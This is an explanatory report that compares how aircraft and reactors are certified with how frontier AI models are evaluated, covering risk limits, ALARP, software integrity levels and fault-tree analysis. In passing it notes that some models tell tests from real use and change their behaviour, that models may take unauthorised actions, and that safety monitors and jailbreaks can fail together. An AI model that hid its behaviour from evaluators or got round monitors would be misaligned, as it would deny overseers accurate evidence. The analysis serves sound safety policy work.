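# Standardising AI safety evaluation: what safety engineering in aviation, nuclear power and other fields can offer

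## How aircraft and reactors are shown to be safe, and how AI models are tested

Safety evaluation means finding out whether a technology is safe enough to use and producing evidence that lets others check that judgement. Manufacturers and public authorities in civil aviation and nuclear power have done this under law for decades. The companies that build frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available) have done it for a few years, mostly under their own rules.

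All of these fields have developers, evaluators and regulators. Developers build the product and put it into use. They include aircraft manufacturers, reactor vendors, the utilities that run reactors, and AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Evaluators, who may work inside or outside the developer, test the product or examine the developer's safety practices. Regulators are public authorities with legal power to set requirements, demand information, and permit or stop an activity.

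### An airliner

A company that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States begins by briefing the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and applying for a type certificate, which is the approval of a design. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) lists the separate duties of the company and the agency at every stage from then on. The FAA assigns a project manager and fixes the certification basis, the set of rules that the design has to meet. If a novel feature does not fit the existing rules, the FAA can write special conditions for it, grant an exemption, or accept another solution that the applicant has shown to be equally safe.

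Next, the applicant drafts certification plans that state how it will show compliance with each regulation, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. Before the decisive tests, the FAA checks that the proposed methods are technically sound and settles the acceptance criteria, so both sides know in advance what will count as a pass.

Then the company runs its ground and flight tests, submits the engineering data and fixes any problems. FAA inspectors check that the prototypes match the documented design, because testing a different aircraft would reveal little about that design. The agency also authorises and oversees the official flight tests. It delegates some of its checking to the manufacturer's employees, and a guide it wrote jointly with industry describes gradually reducing its direct involvement.

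In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Alp lists four purposes of testing in this process: helping to develop the design, verifying that it works and is robust, demonstrating compliance to the authority, and confirming that the aircraft as built matches the design, complies with the regulations and is fit to fly. The last two require rules to comply with. Alp calls testing the centrepiece of compliance, though applicants can also rely on analysis, inspection or a system's architecture.

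Under FAA rules, an applicant for a type certificate must show compliance with all applicable requirements, tell the agency how it did so, and finally sign a statement certifying that it has complied. The FAA then issues the certificate. *Airworthiness*, a handbook on certification, explains that operating an aircraft requires a separate airworthiness certificate. Mass production also requires a production certificate, for which the FAA audits the factory and its quality system.

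The manufacturer's duties continue after an aircraft enters service, as part of what is called continued airworthiness. The FAA's *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* requires the holder of a design approval to provide Instructions for Continued Airworthiness, which airlines and mechanics use to keep the aircraft safe to fly. A major design change must go through a separate approval process, according to the FAA's *Original Design Approval Process*. If the change is so extensive that the agency would have to investigate compliance almost from scratch, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate.

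### A reactor

In reactor licensing, the same parties do similar work but rely more on analysis. This is because they can't safely test a full-size power station's containment by causing a meltdown, whereas a test pilot can fly a prototype aircraft to the edge of its permitted range.

In the United States, the applicant is usually the utility that will own or run the plant, and it applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The main part of the application is a safety analysis report, in which the applicant describes the site and the plant, works through a set of accidents, and calculates whether, in each one, the safety systems would keep the fuel cooled and the radioactive material contained. The set of accidents follows from the design basis, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) define in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* as the worst-case environmental challenges that the system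 must address, such as the largest credible tsunami or the biggest object that could crash into the reactor building.

NRC engineers review the report, send the applicant written questions, run some calculations of their own, and publish their findings in a safety evaluation report. A standing committee of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also gives the commissioners its opinion. The NRC then grants or refuses the licence. The older of two licensing routes requires a permit to build and later a licence to operate, while the newer route combines them.

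Inspection starts during construction and continues throughout the plant's operation. The NRC stations inspectors at operating plants, where they watch daily work and can examine records and equipment. The operator may make some changes without NRC approval, but changes beyond set limits require a licence amendment.

### A frontier model

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, having assessed it against the company's own Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the framework covers abilities that could lead to severe harm in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For these it sets two capability thresholds, High and the more advanced Critical, which are levels of ability at which the company has said it will add safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help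 in creating a known threat, while Critical includes helping an expert to develop a dangerous new one.

Once OpenAI judged that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, it encrypted the stored copies, monitored the model's use of tools, and required an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model behaves as intended) before its own staff could use the model more widely.

OpenAI's staff then measured Astra's capabilities. It scored about 56% on 322 virology troubleshooting questions. The "indicative threshold" was 31%, roughly the score of a virologist at the 80th percentile. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of the four biology tests for High and on none of the four for Critical. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's experts had Astra try to break into a widely used browser without expert hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some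 protections, and 12 hours later it had one on the official release. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement.

Outside evaluators also had access to the model before release. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested its biological abilities and safeguards. Irregular, a security company, set Astra 226 hacking challenges. Astra solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so the results of OpenAI's own experiments were more alarming, perhaps because the targets and the length of the runs differed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examined how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning. It could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent, and it noted that limited testing time had made its analysis less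 thorough.

This outside access depends heavily on the developer's consent. A week after Astra's release, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had previously worked together.

OpenAI wrote an internal report on Astra's safeguards to inform its launch decision. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. OpenAI published the system card on the day of release. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes such cards as technical reports on how AI systems are developed, evaluated and deployed. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to Astra's card that the absence of observed failures does not establish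 reliability across settings.

In aircraft certification terms, OpenAI was the applicant, wrote the certification basis, chose the means of compliance and made the final finding. Outsiders contributed evidence, some of it substantial, but OpenAI released the model without a certificate from any of them.

### What the different AI tests measure

The term "evaluation" covers tests that measure different things. A capability evaluation, such as the virology questions or the browser attack, measures what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more.

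Propensity evaluations test what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for harm, rather than what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, although it was the more dangerous of the two when measured by capability.

Safeguard testing checks whether the protections around a model work. SecureBio found that a safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. Four private firms also attacked the safeguards and found no jailbreak (a way of getting round them) that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. These results depend on the configuration as much as on the model. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, with safeguards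 that block work in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5, with those safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. A capability score for one form is therefore weak evidence about the risk of releasing the other.

In a human uplift study, researchers give some participants access to the model and others only ordinary resources, then compare how well the two groups do a task, ideally in a real laboratory. This comes closest to measuring what the High threshold for biology describes, but it is slow and expensive. OpenAI had run such studies on earlier models. For Astra, it relied largely on written tests instead and said that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

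An audit of the organisation examines the company rather than the model's answers. It checks whether the company follows its own framework, who can delay a launch, and how the company handles incidents. Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. OpenAI announced in November that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors" of how it evaluates and manages risk. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes researchers who think the programme falls far short of what the company had promised.

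### Three meanings of "standard"

Calls to standardise this work are ambiguous, because "standard" can mean a required outcome, a test method or a management process. The airliner had to satisfy all three. One required outcome, which Bloomfield and Rushby cite, is that no single fault in a civil aircraft may cause a catastrophic failure. The test methods are in the certification plans. The management process is the quality system that the FAA audits before it allows mass production.

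Meeting one kind of standard does not imply meeting another. A factory with an excellent quality system can still consistently build products to a bad design, and a laboratory can follow a test method exactly even if nobody has decided what score is good enough.

Frontier AI has plenty of test methods. The virology test, for instance, has a fixed set of questions and gives credit only when a response picks every true statement and no false one. Developers' frameworks are largely management processes, which set out when to test, who advises and who decides. Few required outcomes exist. OpenAI's indicative thresholds resemble them, but the company chose them itself. For three new biology tests, it wrote that setting a threshold was difficult and that it had drawn on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Even a well-chosen threshold of this sort marks a level of ability, whereas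 public authorities set limits on harm for aircraft and reactors.

### The case for the comparison, and the main differences

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have spent their careers assuring critical systems such as flight controls, start their argument from the accident record. They divide safety engineering into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards (states of the system that can lead to harm), write safety requirements, and check that they address every hazard. Then they specify how the system will work, verify that the built system meets the requirements, and assemble the results into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

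Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft has had an accident because verification failed. They trace accidents to earlier steps, where engineers missed a hazard or wrote the wrong requirement. In the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, nobody had dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. If the same pattern holds for AI, a developer that puts most of its effort into testing the finished model is concentrating on the step that has caused the fewest accidents in aviation.

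Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that critical systems require orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones. In their experience, engineers cannot reach that level by applying everyday methods more carefully and need different ones, such as independent guards that check a system's behaviour while it runs. In 2024 they found no mention of such layered designs in the company and government frameworks they examined. That finding is now dated, since OpenAI surrounds Astra with separate monitors that can block an answer or halt a task. But the guards Bloomfield and Rushby describe must themselves be highly assured, and OpenAI warns that its monitor for misaligned behaviour may miss some cases or act only after the harm has occurred.

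Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their eight steps are hard to apply to frontier models. The main differences are these:

- Nobody has a full specification of a frontier model. Engineers verify flight software against a description of how it works, whereas a model acquires its behaviour in training, and its developers do not understand in detail how it works.
- The model is for general use. An autopilot has a known aeroplane around it and a trained pilot in front of it. A frontier model goes to the untrained public, and into products whose makers the developer may never meet.
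- People will misuse it deliberately. Safety engineers traditionally treat attacks as a matter of security, separate from safety. For Astra's hacking ability, a malicious user is one of OpenAI's two main risk pathways; the other is unauthorised action by the model itself.
- It changes fast. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview came out on 7 April and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, 108 days later. In between came Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and then Claude Sonnet 5, with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 30 June. The tests wear out too: OpenAI has retired the ones it used for High capability in cybersecurity, because recent models score too well on them.
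- There are few accident statistics. Aviation has decades of data behind its methods. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by a panel of 96 experts, warned that policymakers will often have to weigh the benefits and risks of imminent advances without a large body of scientific evidence.
- Some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A wing under load in a test rig bends as it would in flight.

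## How much risk is acceptable, and who sets the limit

A safety test has no pass mark until someone decides how much risk to accept. AI developers mostly decide this for themselves. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compared nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, and found that government agencies in those industries commonly define the acceptable level by weighing the technology's benefits against the harm it could do.

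### Aviation: one in a billion

Thousands of things can fail on an airliner, and most of them matter little. The manufacturer therefore sorts failures by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it, and the worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is the agency's guidance on the rule for large aircraft, gives these limits:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
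|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

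British regulators worked out the one-in-a-billion figure after setting safety targets for Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They therefore set a limit of one in 10 million hours for all such faults together. Adding up every hazard on a real aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one in a billion flight hours. The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982 and has kept the numbers because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

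The limit therefore applies to each failure condition separately, though people often misread it as a limit on all catastrophic accidents. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), which compares AI developers' frameworks with older risk standards, describes one in a billion as aviation's acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. But the FAA states that its values are not accident-rate goals. On the Concorde arithmetic, a hundred failure conditions at that limit add up to one in 10 million, and crashes from other causes increase the total.

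The FAA requires more than meeting the number. With narrow exceptions, it does not let any single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is. It also limits hidden faults, because an aircraft could otherwise spend a long time one fault away from disaster without anybody knowing. In one of the FAA's examples, a catastrophe requires both a fault with a 1 in 4 million chance of occurring during the flight and a hidden fault with a 1 in 250 chance of already being there. The combined chance is exactly one in a billion, which meets the number, but the design still fails because the FAA wants the chance of the hidden fault to be no higher than 1 in 1,000.

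### American reactors: a thousandth of the risks people already face

For decades American nuclear regulators set no numerical limit on risk. They required designs that could withstand a set of hypothetical accidents under cautious assumptions, and did not calculate the remaining risk. No method for calculating it existed until 1975, according to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Shortly after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards urged the agency to set numerical goals. The NRC tried out a draft for two years and adopted a final policy in 1986.

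Under the policy, a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of individuals. The risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numerical objectives show whether plants achieve this:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
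- For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

Many industry commenters wanted 1%, but the commissioners chose 0.1% so that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern about it. That choice was a judgement about how much risk neighbours should have to accept, which no engineering calculation could have produced. In their 1980 draft, the advisers had compared nuclear power with coal. They estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity.

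Because it's hard to calculate cancer deaths several miles from a plant, engineers mostly work with simpler substitutes. One is the frequency of severe damage to the reactor core, which should be below 1 in 10,000 per year of operation. The other is the frequency of a large release of radioactive material. In 1986 the commissioners proposed that this should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but they did not define "large". NRC staff worked on a definition for years, then concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives behind it. The commissioners let them stop in 1993. Staff later settled on a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year for a large *early* release, meaning one that happens before people nearby can evacuate. They used existing risk calculations to find the level needed to meet the objective for prompt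 deaths.

The NRC uses these goals to judge whether its regulations are strict enough. Meeting the goals is not enough to get a licence, because an applicant has to comply with the regulations. The goals cover only deaths. Staff pointed out that contaminated land can be a major consequence of an accident, as at Chernobyl, but the commissioners never adopted a goal for it, even after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

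Regulators can also loosen such limits. ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026) reported in July that the NRC wanted to drop a principle that had minimised radiation exposure for 50 years. In September the agency proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight to carry out an executive order (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026).

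### Britain: as low as reasonably practicable

British law puts more of the burden on the company. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, expects companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces the test to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment in a case against the National Coal Board. The owner of a hazard has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can refuse a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if it fails an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In HSE's deliberately extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate.

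This weighing takes place between two bounds, which HSE sets out in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The upper bound is a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. Above it, HSE normally rules out the activity whatever its benefits. The lower bound is 1 in a million a year for both groups. Below it, HSE regards the risk as broadly acceptable and usually asks only for simple precautions. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces the scheme to a 1992 HSE document on nuclear power stations.

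HSE sets the lower bound at one in a million because that is tiny compared with the background risk of dying, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime, and because people accept similar risks when they use gas and electricity. It bases the upper limits on international agreements and the activities that are hardest to control. HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000.

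HSE proposes a separate limit for disasters because the public reacts differently to fifty deaths in one accident than to fifty scattered over the country. Under this limit, an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger to nearby residents, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements were made. The limit therefore rests on a political decision by people whom voters could remove from office.

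If a technology is too new to have established good practice, HSE expects the company to follow the nearest existing practice as far as it applies, then look for further measures and adopt them unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. A developer could apply that test to an AI model now, even without good data. But someone other than the developer would have to judge what is disproportionate, and the test alone cannot establish that the remaining risk is tolerable.

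### From the severity of a failure to the care required

Failure rates work well for a valve because engineers can measure how quickly it wears out. Software fails because it contains mistakes, not because it wears out, and nobody can test-fly an aircraft long enough to show that a mistake will surface less than once in a billion hours. Aviation regulators therefore look at how carefully the manufacturer has developed and checked the software.

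The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA publishes and the FAA accepts as a means of compliance. It has five levels, based on the severity of the failure the software could contribute to. The level determines which objectives the developer must meet, such as tracing every requirement to the code that implements it. For some objectives, someone other than the author must check the work.

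| Worst effect of a failure | Software level | Objectives | With independent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | D | 26 | 2 |
| None | E | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that a program in the flight-control computer could push the aircraft's nose down by itself. If the engineers judge that the pilots could not recover, the failure is classed as catastrophic. The manufacturer then has to show that it will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours and that no single fault can cause it, and has to develop the software to Level A. If the engineers decide that the pilots would recover, but only under an excessive workload, the failure is hazardous and Level B is enough. Level B drops only two of Level A's objectives, but twelve of its independent checks. If they decide that the pilots would merely be busier,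 the software drops to Level C. An overly optimistic judgement about the pilots therefore weakens all the later safety work, and even careful work at Level C will not reveal that the software belonged at Level A.

Engineers in chemical plants and other industries use a similar scheme from the international standard IEC 61508. It has four safety integrity levels, and these do come with failure rates. For a safety system that acts only in an emergency, Level 1 means it fails less than once in 10 emergencies, Level 2 less than once in 100, Level 3 less than once in 1,000 and Level 4 less than once in 10,000. For a system that works continuously, the limits run from 1 dangerous failure in 100,000 hours at Level 1 to 1 in 100 million hours at Level 4. The standard also prescribes stricter development methods at each higher level, including for software.

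HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 people is one in 5,000 years. For example, a chemical reactor next to a housing estate might overheat once every ten years and kill 50 people if its automatic shutdown failed. To meet the limit, the shutdown may fail at most once in 500 emergencies, which falls in Level 2. But other accidents at the site could probably kill 50 people too. If the company gives this accident only a tenth of the total allowance, the shutdown may fail at most once in 5,000 emergencies, which requires Level 3. The NRC's advisers supported a similar rule for nuclear reactors, under which no single issue should use up more than about 10% of a safety goal.

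### What AI developers have instead

AI developers' frameworks contain what looks like the start of this chain. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It then moves to capability thresholds without first stating how rare such harm must be, which an aviation engineer would expect to come next.

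Ziosi and colleagues found the same gap in the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. Most thresholds were descriptions in words, and the developers seldom justified them or explained how uncertainty had affected them. Anthropic, among the most explicit, said it had loosely modelled its safety levels on the American government's levels for laboratories that handle dangerous biological material. Neither the descriptions nor the explanations clearly connected a threshold to the likelihood and severity of harm. It is also unclear whether a tier represents the same level of risk in different domains. In aviation, Level A software is software whose failure could be catastrophic, whether it runs the engines or the flight controls. OpenAI uses the word High for both biology and cybersecurity, but has not shown that the two carry equal risk.

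In practice, a capability threshold works more like an integrity level than like a risk limit. It obliges the developer to take more care, just as a catastrophic failure condition obliges a manufacturer to use Level A. The difference is that DO-178C levels sit beneath a limit that a regulator has set, whereas the AI thresholds have nothing above them. (The proposed AI Assurance Levels don't fill this gap, because they grade the confidence that an audit provides.)

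The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that by July 2026, after several rewrites, five American developers had published fuller frameworks, but that these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and clear authority to decide. The institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

European rules encourage developers to state their criteria for acceptable risk. Developers can sign the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, normally using measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, to which they may add estimates of risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the Code, they must then base decisions to develop, release or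 use a model on whether the risks are acceptable. The Code does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so two signatories could accept very different risks and both comply.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed going further in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). For example, a limit might be that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They did not specify the numbers. They thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to base release decisions on directly, so they recommended that companies use risk limits to choose their capability thresholds and then rely mainly on those thresholds. In the long run, they wanted regulators to set the risk limits. The NRC's approach is similar in that it has an underlying safety goal but uses simpler substitutes for everyday decisions.

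### Who may accept the risk

Some risk always remains after safeguards, and somebody has to accept it on behalf of the people exposed. The Future of Life Institute compared who accepts this risk under the frameworks developers had in 2025.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision together. It then went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. OpenAI's leadership could reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and a board committee could reverse the leadership's decision. Google DeepMind named several internal councils that might review its response when a model reaches a threshold, but did not specify which of them would make the final decision.

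OpenAI's arrangement is the clearest of the three, but its weak point is that the leadership can override the advisory group. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power in its 2026 index. The institute also reports that it is still unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of the executives. Anthropic has since replaced its framework, and the institute criticises the new version for retreating from an earlier commitment to pause.

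Clearer job titles would only partly help. Everybody on these lists works for the developer, sits on its board or belongs to a body it created, and nobody represents the people who would be harmed. Standards such as ISO 31000 place responsibility for managing risk with top management, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, so the executives' role is normal. But unlike executives in other industries, they don't work within a limit set by someone outside the company. The head of an aircraft manufacturer can decide to spend more on safety than the FAA requires, but cannot decide to accept one catastrophic failure in a million hours.

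An upper bound also has to hold when it is inconvenient. xAI's 2025 framework noted that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. HSE would accept that argument for risks in the tolerable region, but would normally reject it for risks above the upper bound. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as they approach their red lines, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A limit that lapses when a competitor crosses it gives the public no fixed protection, though there may be a reasonable case for it, since a pause by one company might just hand the lead to a less careful one.

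### Are numbers meaningless without failure rates?

The obvious objection to a numerical risk limit for AI is that nobody could tell whether a model met it. Engineers calculating an aircraft's risk start from the known failure rates of its parts. A frontier model has no such parts, and much of the danger depends on what malicious people decide to do with it. Any estimate of its risk would be a guess, and a precise figure might be mistaken for a measurement.

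Regulators in aviation and nuclear power do not set numerical limits for every risk. The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk, and said it would do everything necessary to keep that risk very low. The FAA applies its probability limits only to hazards it calls "statistically controllable". It exempts some emergency evacuation equipment because too many factors affect an evacuation to calculate the odds, and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. Even where numerical limits do apply, people misuse them, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues complain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. Aviation and nuclear power therefore offer no ready-made limit for deliberate misuse of AI.

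The NRC's advisers made the best case for setting numerical goals before risk can be calculated reliably. When they called for such goals in 1979, the method for calculating reactor risk was four years old. They acknowledged that engineering judgement would often be the only basis for a decision, and argued that goals would give that judgement a standard to work to. In 1987 they listed flaws in the calculations, including poor data and physical processes that nobody fully understood, but still concluded that the goals would help regulators and industry make more balanced and consistent decisions.

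The evidence that they were right is only modest. When NRC staff tested the draft goals against a few past decisions, the goals generally led to the same choices, though the result depended on how staff applied them and treated the uncertainties. This suggests that the goals were sensible, but doesn't show that they improved anything.

A made-up example shows how a limit could help with AI. Take HSE's limit of one accident killing 50 people every 5,000 years, and assume that an accident a hundred times worse must be a hundred times rarer. An event that kills 5,000 people may then happen once in 500,000 years, although HSE warns that its criterion may not suit very different kinds of risk. Now suppose that ten groups a year would seriously try to use a certain model for a biological attack on that scale, that the model's help would raise each group's chance of success by one percentage point,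 and that safeguards would stop nine groups in ten from getting the help. The model would then add about one attack every hundred years, which is 5,000 times the limit. Even if each of the three guesses overstated the danger tenfold, the risk would still be five times the limit, so even this very rough estimate is good enough to decide the case.

It also means that someone who thinks the model is safe enough has to say which of the three guesses is wrong and by how much, and a researcher can then study that guess. A threshold such as "meaningful help to a novice" leaves all three implicit in the word "meaningful".

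This stops working when the estimate is close to the limit, because slightly different guesses would then reverse the answer, and a developer that wants to launch has an incentive to choose the guesses that favour launching. The NRC's commissioners faced a milder version of this problem in 1990, when they decided that the calculations were still too uncertain for numerical goals to serve as licensing requirements but told staff to consider the goals routinely when writing regulations. A public authority could similarly use a limit for AI to check whether a developer has set its capability thresholds at the right level, long before anyone could certify a model against that limit.

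## Finding what could go wrong, and deciding what counts as the system

Hazard analysis is the search for ways a system could cause harm. If engineers overlook one, they set no risk limit for it, build no safeguard against it and run no test for it. Bloomfield and Rushby count hazard analysis among the most important, difficult and failure-prone steps in safety engineering. Engineers usually combine several methods, because each starts from a different point and can miss different hazards.

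### Starting from what the system does

An aircraft manufacturer begins with a functional hazard assessment, which the FAA recommends for identifying failure conditions. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, such as slowing down on the runway, and ask what would happen if the aircraft lost each one, performed it only partly or performed it at the wrong moment. Losing the brakes is less dangerous if the crew know before landing, because they can choose a longer runway. Brakes that come on by themselves during take-off are a separate problem. The result is a list of failure conditions, each with a severity class, which engineers can produce before anyone has chosen a pump or written any code.

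The assessment doesn't explain how a failure could come about, and it misses any function that nobody put on the list. It also concentrates on malfunctions. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) says that safety engineers traditionally assumed a system was safe if it worked as intended, but that autonomous vehicles have made them check separately whether the intended behaviour is safe. Concentrating on malfunctions leaves a serious gap for frontier models, because a model that correctly answers a terrorist's question about virology can contribute to harm without malfunctioning.

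AI developers had no clear equivalent of this step in 2025. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that their frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic method for finding hazards. Experts may well think of the right dangers this way, but an outsider can't tell which dangers they dismissed and which they never considered.

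### Working backward and forward

Engineers use a fault tree to work out how a particular failure could happen. They put that failure at the top and trace it back to the combinations of smaller failures, human errors and outside events that could cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen to cause the event above them, and an OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough.

Suppose the event at the top is that someone obtains dangerous instructions from a chatbot. This can happen if the model fails to refuse and a separate monitor fails to block the answer, so these two failures sit under an AND gate. It can also happen if somebody steals a copy of the model, trains away its refusals and runs it without the monitor. An OR gate joins the two routes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines a minimal cut set as the smallest combination of failures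 that causes the event at the top. The first route needs two failures, but the second needs only the theft if removing the refusals is easy. The developer should therefore worry about theft however good the two safeguards are.

To draw a fault tree, engineers need a design and an event to avoid. If they also have failure rates for the items at the bottom, they can calculate the probability of the event at the top. But the tree covers only that event and the causes the engineers thought of.

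An event tree runs the other way, from an initiating event to its possible outcomes. At a reactor, the initiating event might be a power cut. At each branch a safety system or an operator either succeeds or fails, and each path ends in an outcome such as a safe shutdown or a damaged core. For the chatbot, the tree could start with a dangerous request, then branch on whether the model refuses, whether the monitor blocks the answer, and whether staff close the account before its owner can act. The tree gives engineers a set of accident sequences and, if they can put a probability on every branch, the frequency of each. They will miss accidents that begin with an event they left out.

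Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines event trees, which lay out the accident sequences, with fault trees, which give the probability that each safety system fails. Engineers multiply the probabilities along each path, then add up the results for the paths that end badly. This method made the NRC's numerical safety goals possible. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces its first large-scale use to the NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975. A PRA also shows which failures contribute most to the total risk, so an operator knows what to fix first. However, it misses anything the trees leave out, and multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong answer if failures that look separate share a cause.

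### Two safeguards that each miss 2%

The chatbot's model might fail to refuse 2% of dangerous requests, and the monitor might also miss 2%. If they fail independently, both fail in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of cases, so 4 out of every 10,000 dangerous requests get through.

Independence here means that a request that gets past the model's refusals is no more likely than any other to get past the monitor. This is often untrue, because a single cause can make both safeguards fail, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A flood can stop both of a power station's backup pumps, and a request in an obscure language might get past both the model's refusals and the monitor.

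The usual correction is the beta factor, which is the share of a safeguard's failures that come from a cause that also defeats the other safeguard. Take a beta factor of 0.1. A tenth of the 2%, or 0.2% of all cases, then gets past both safeguards together. The remaining failures, 1.8% for each safeguard, are still independent and coincide in 0.018 × 0.018 = 0.0324% of cases. With p for the miss rate and β for the beta factor:

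P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.2% + 0.0324% ≈ 0.23%

About 23 requests in 10,000 now get through, nearly six times as many as if the safeguards failed independently, although each safeguard on its own is as good as before.

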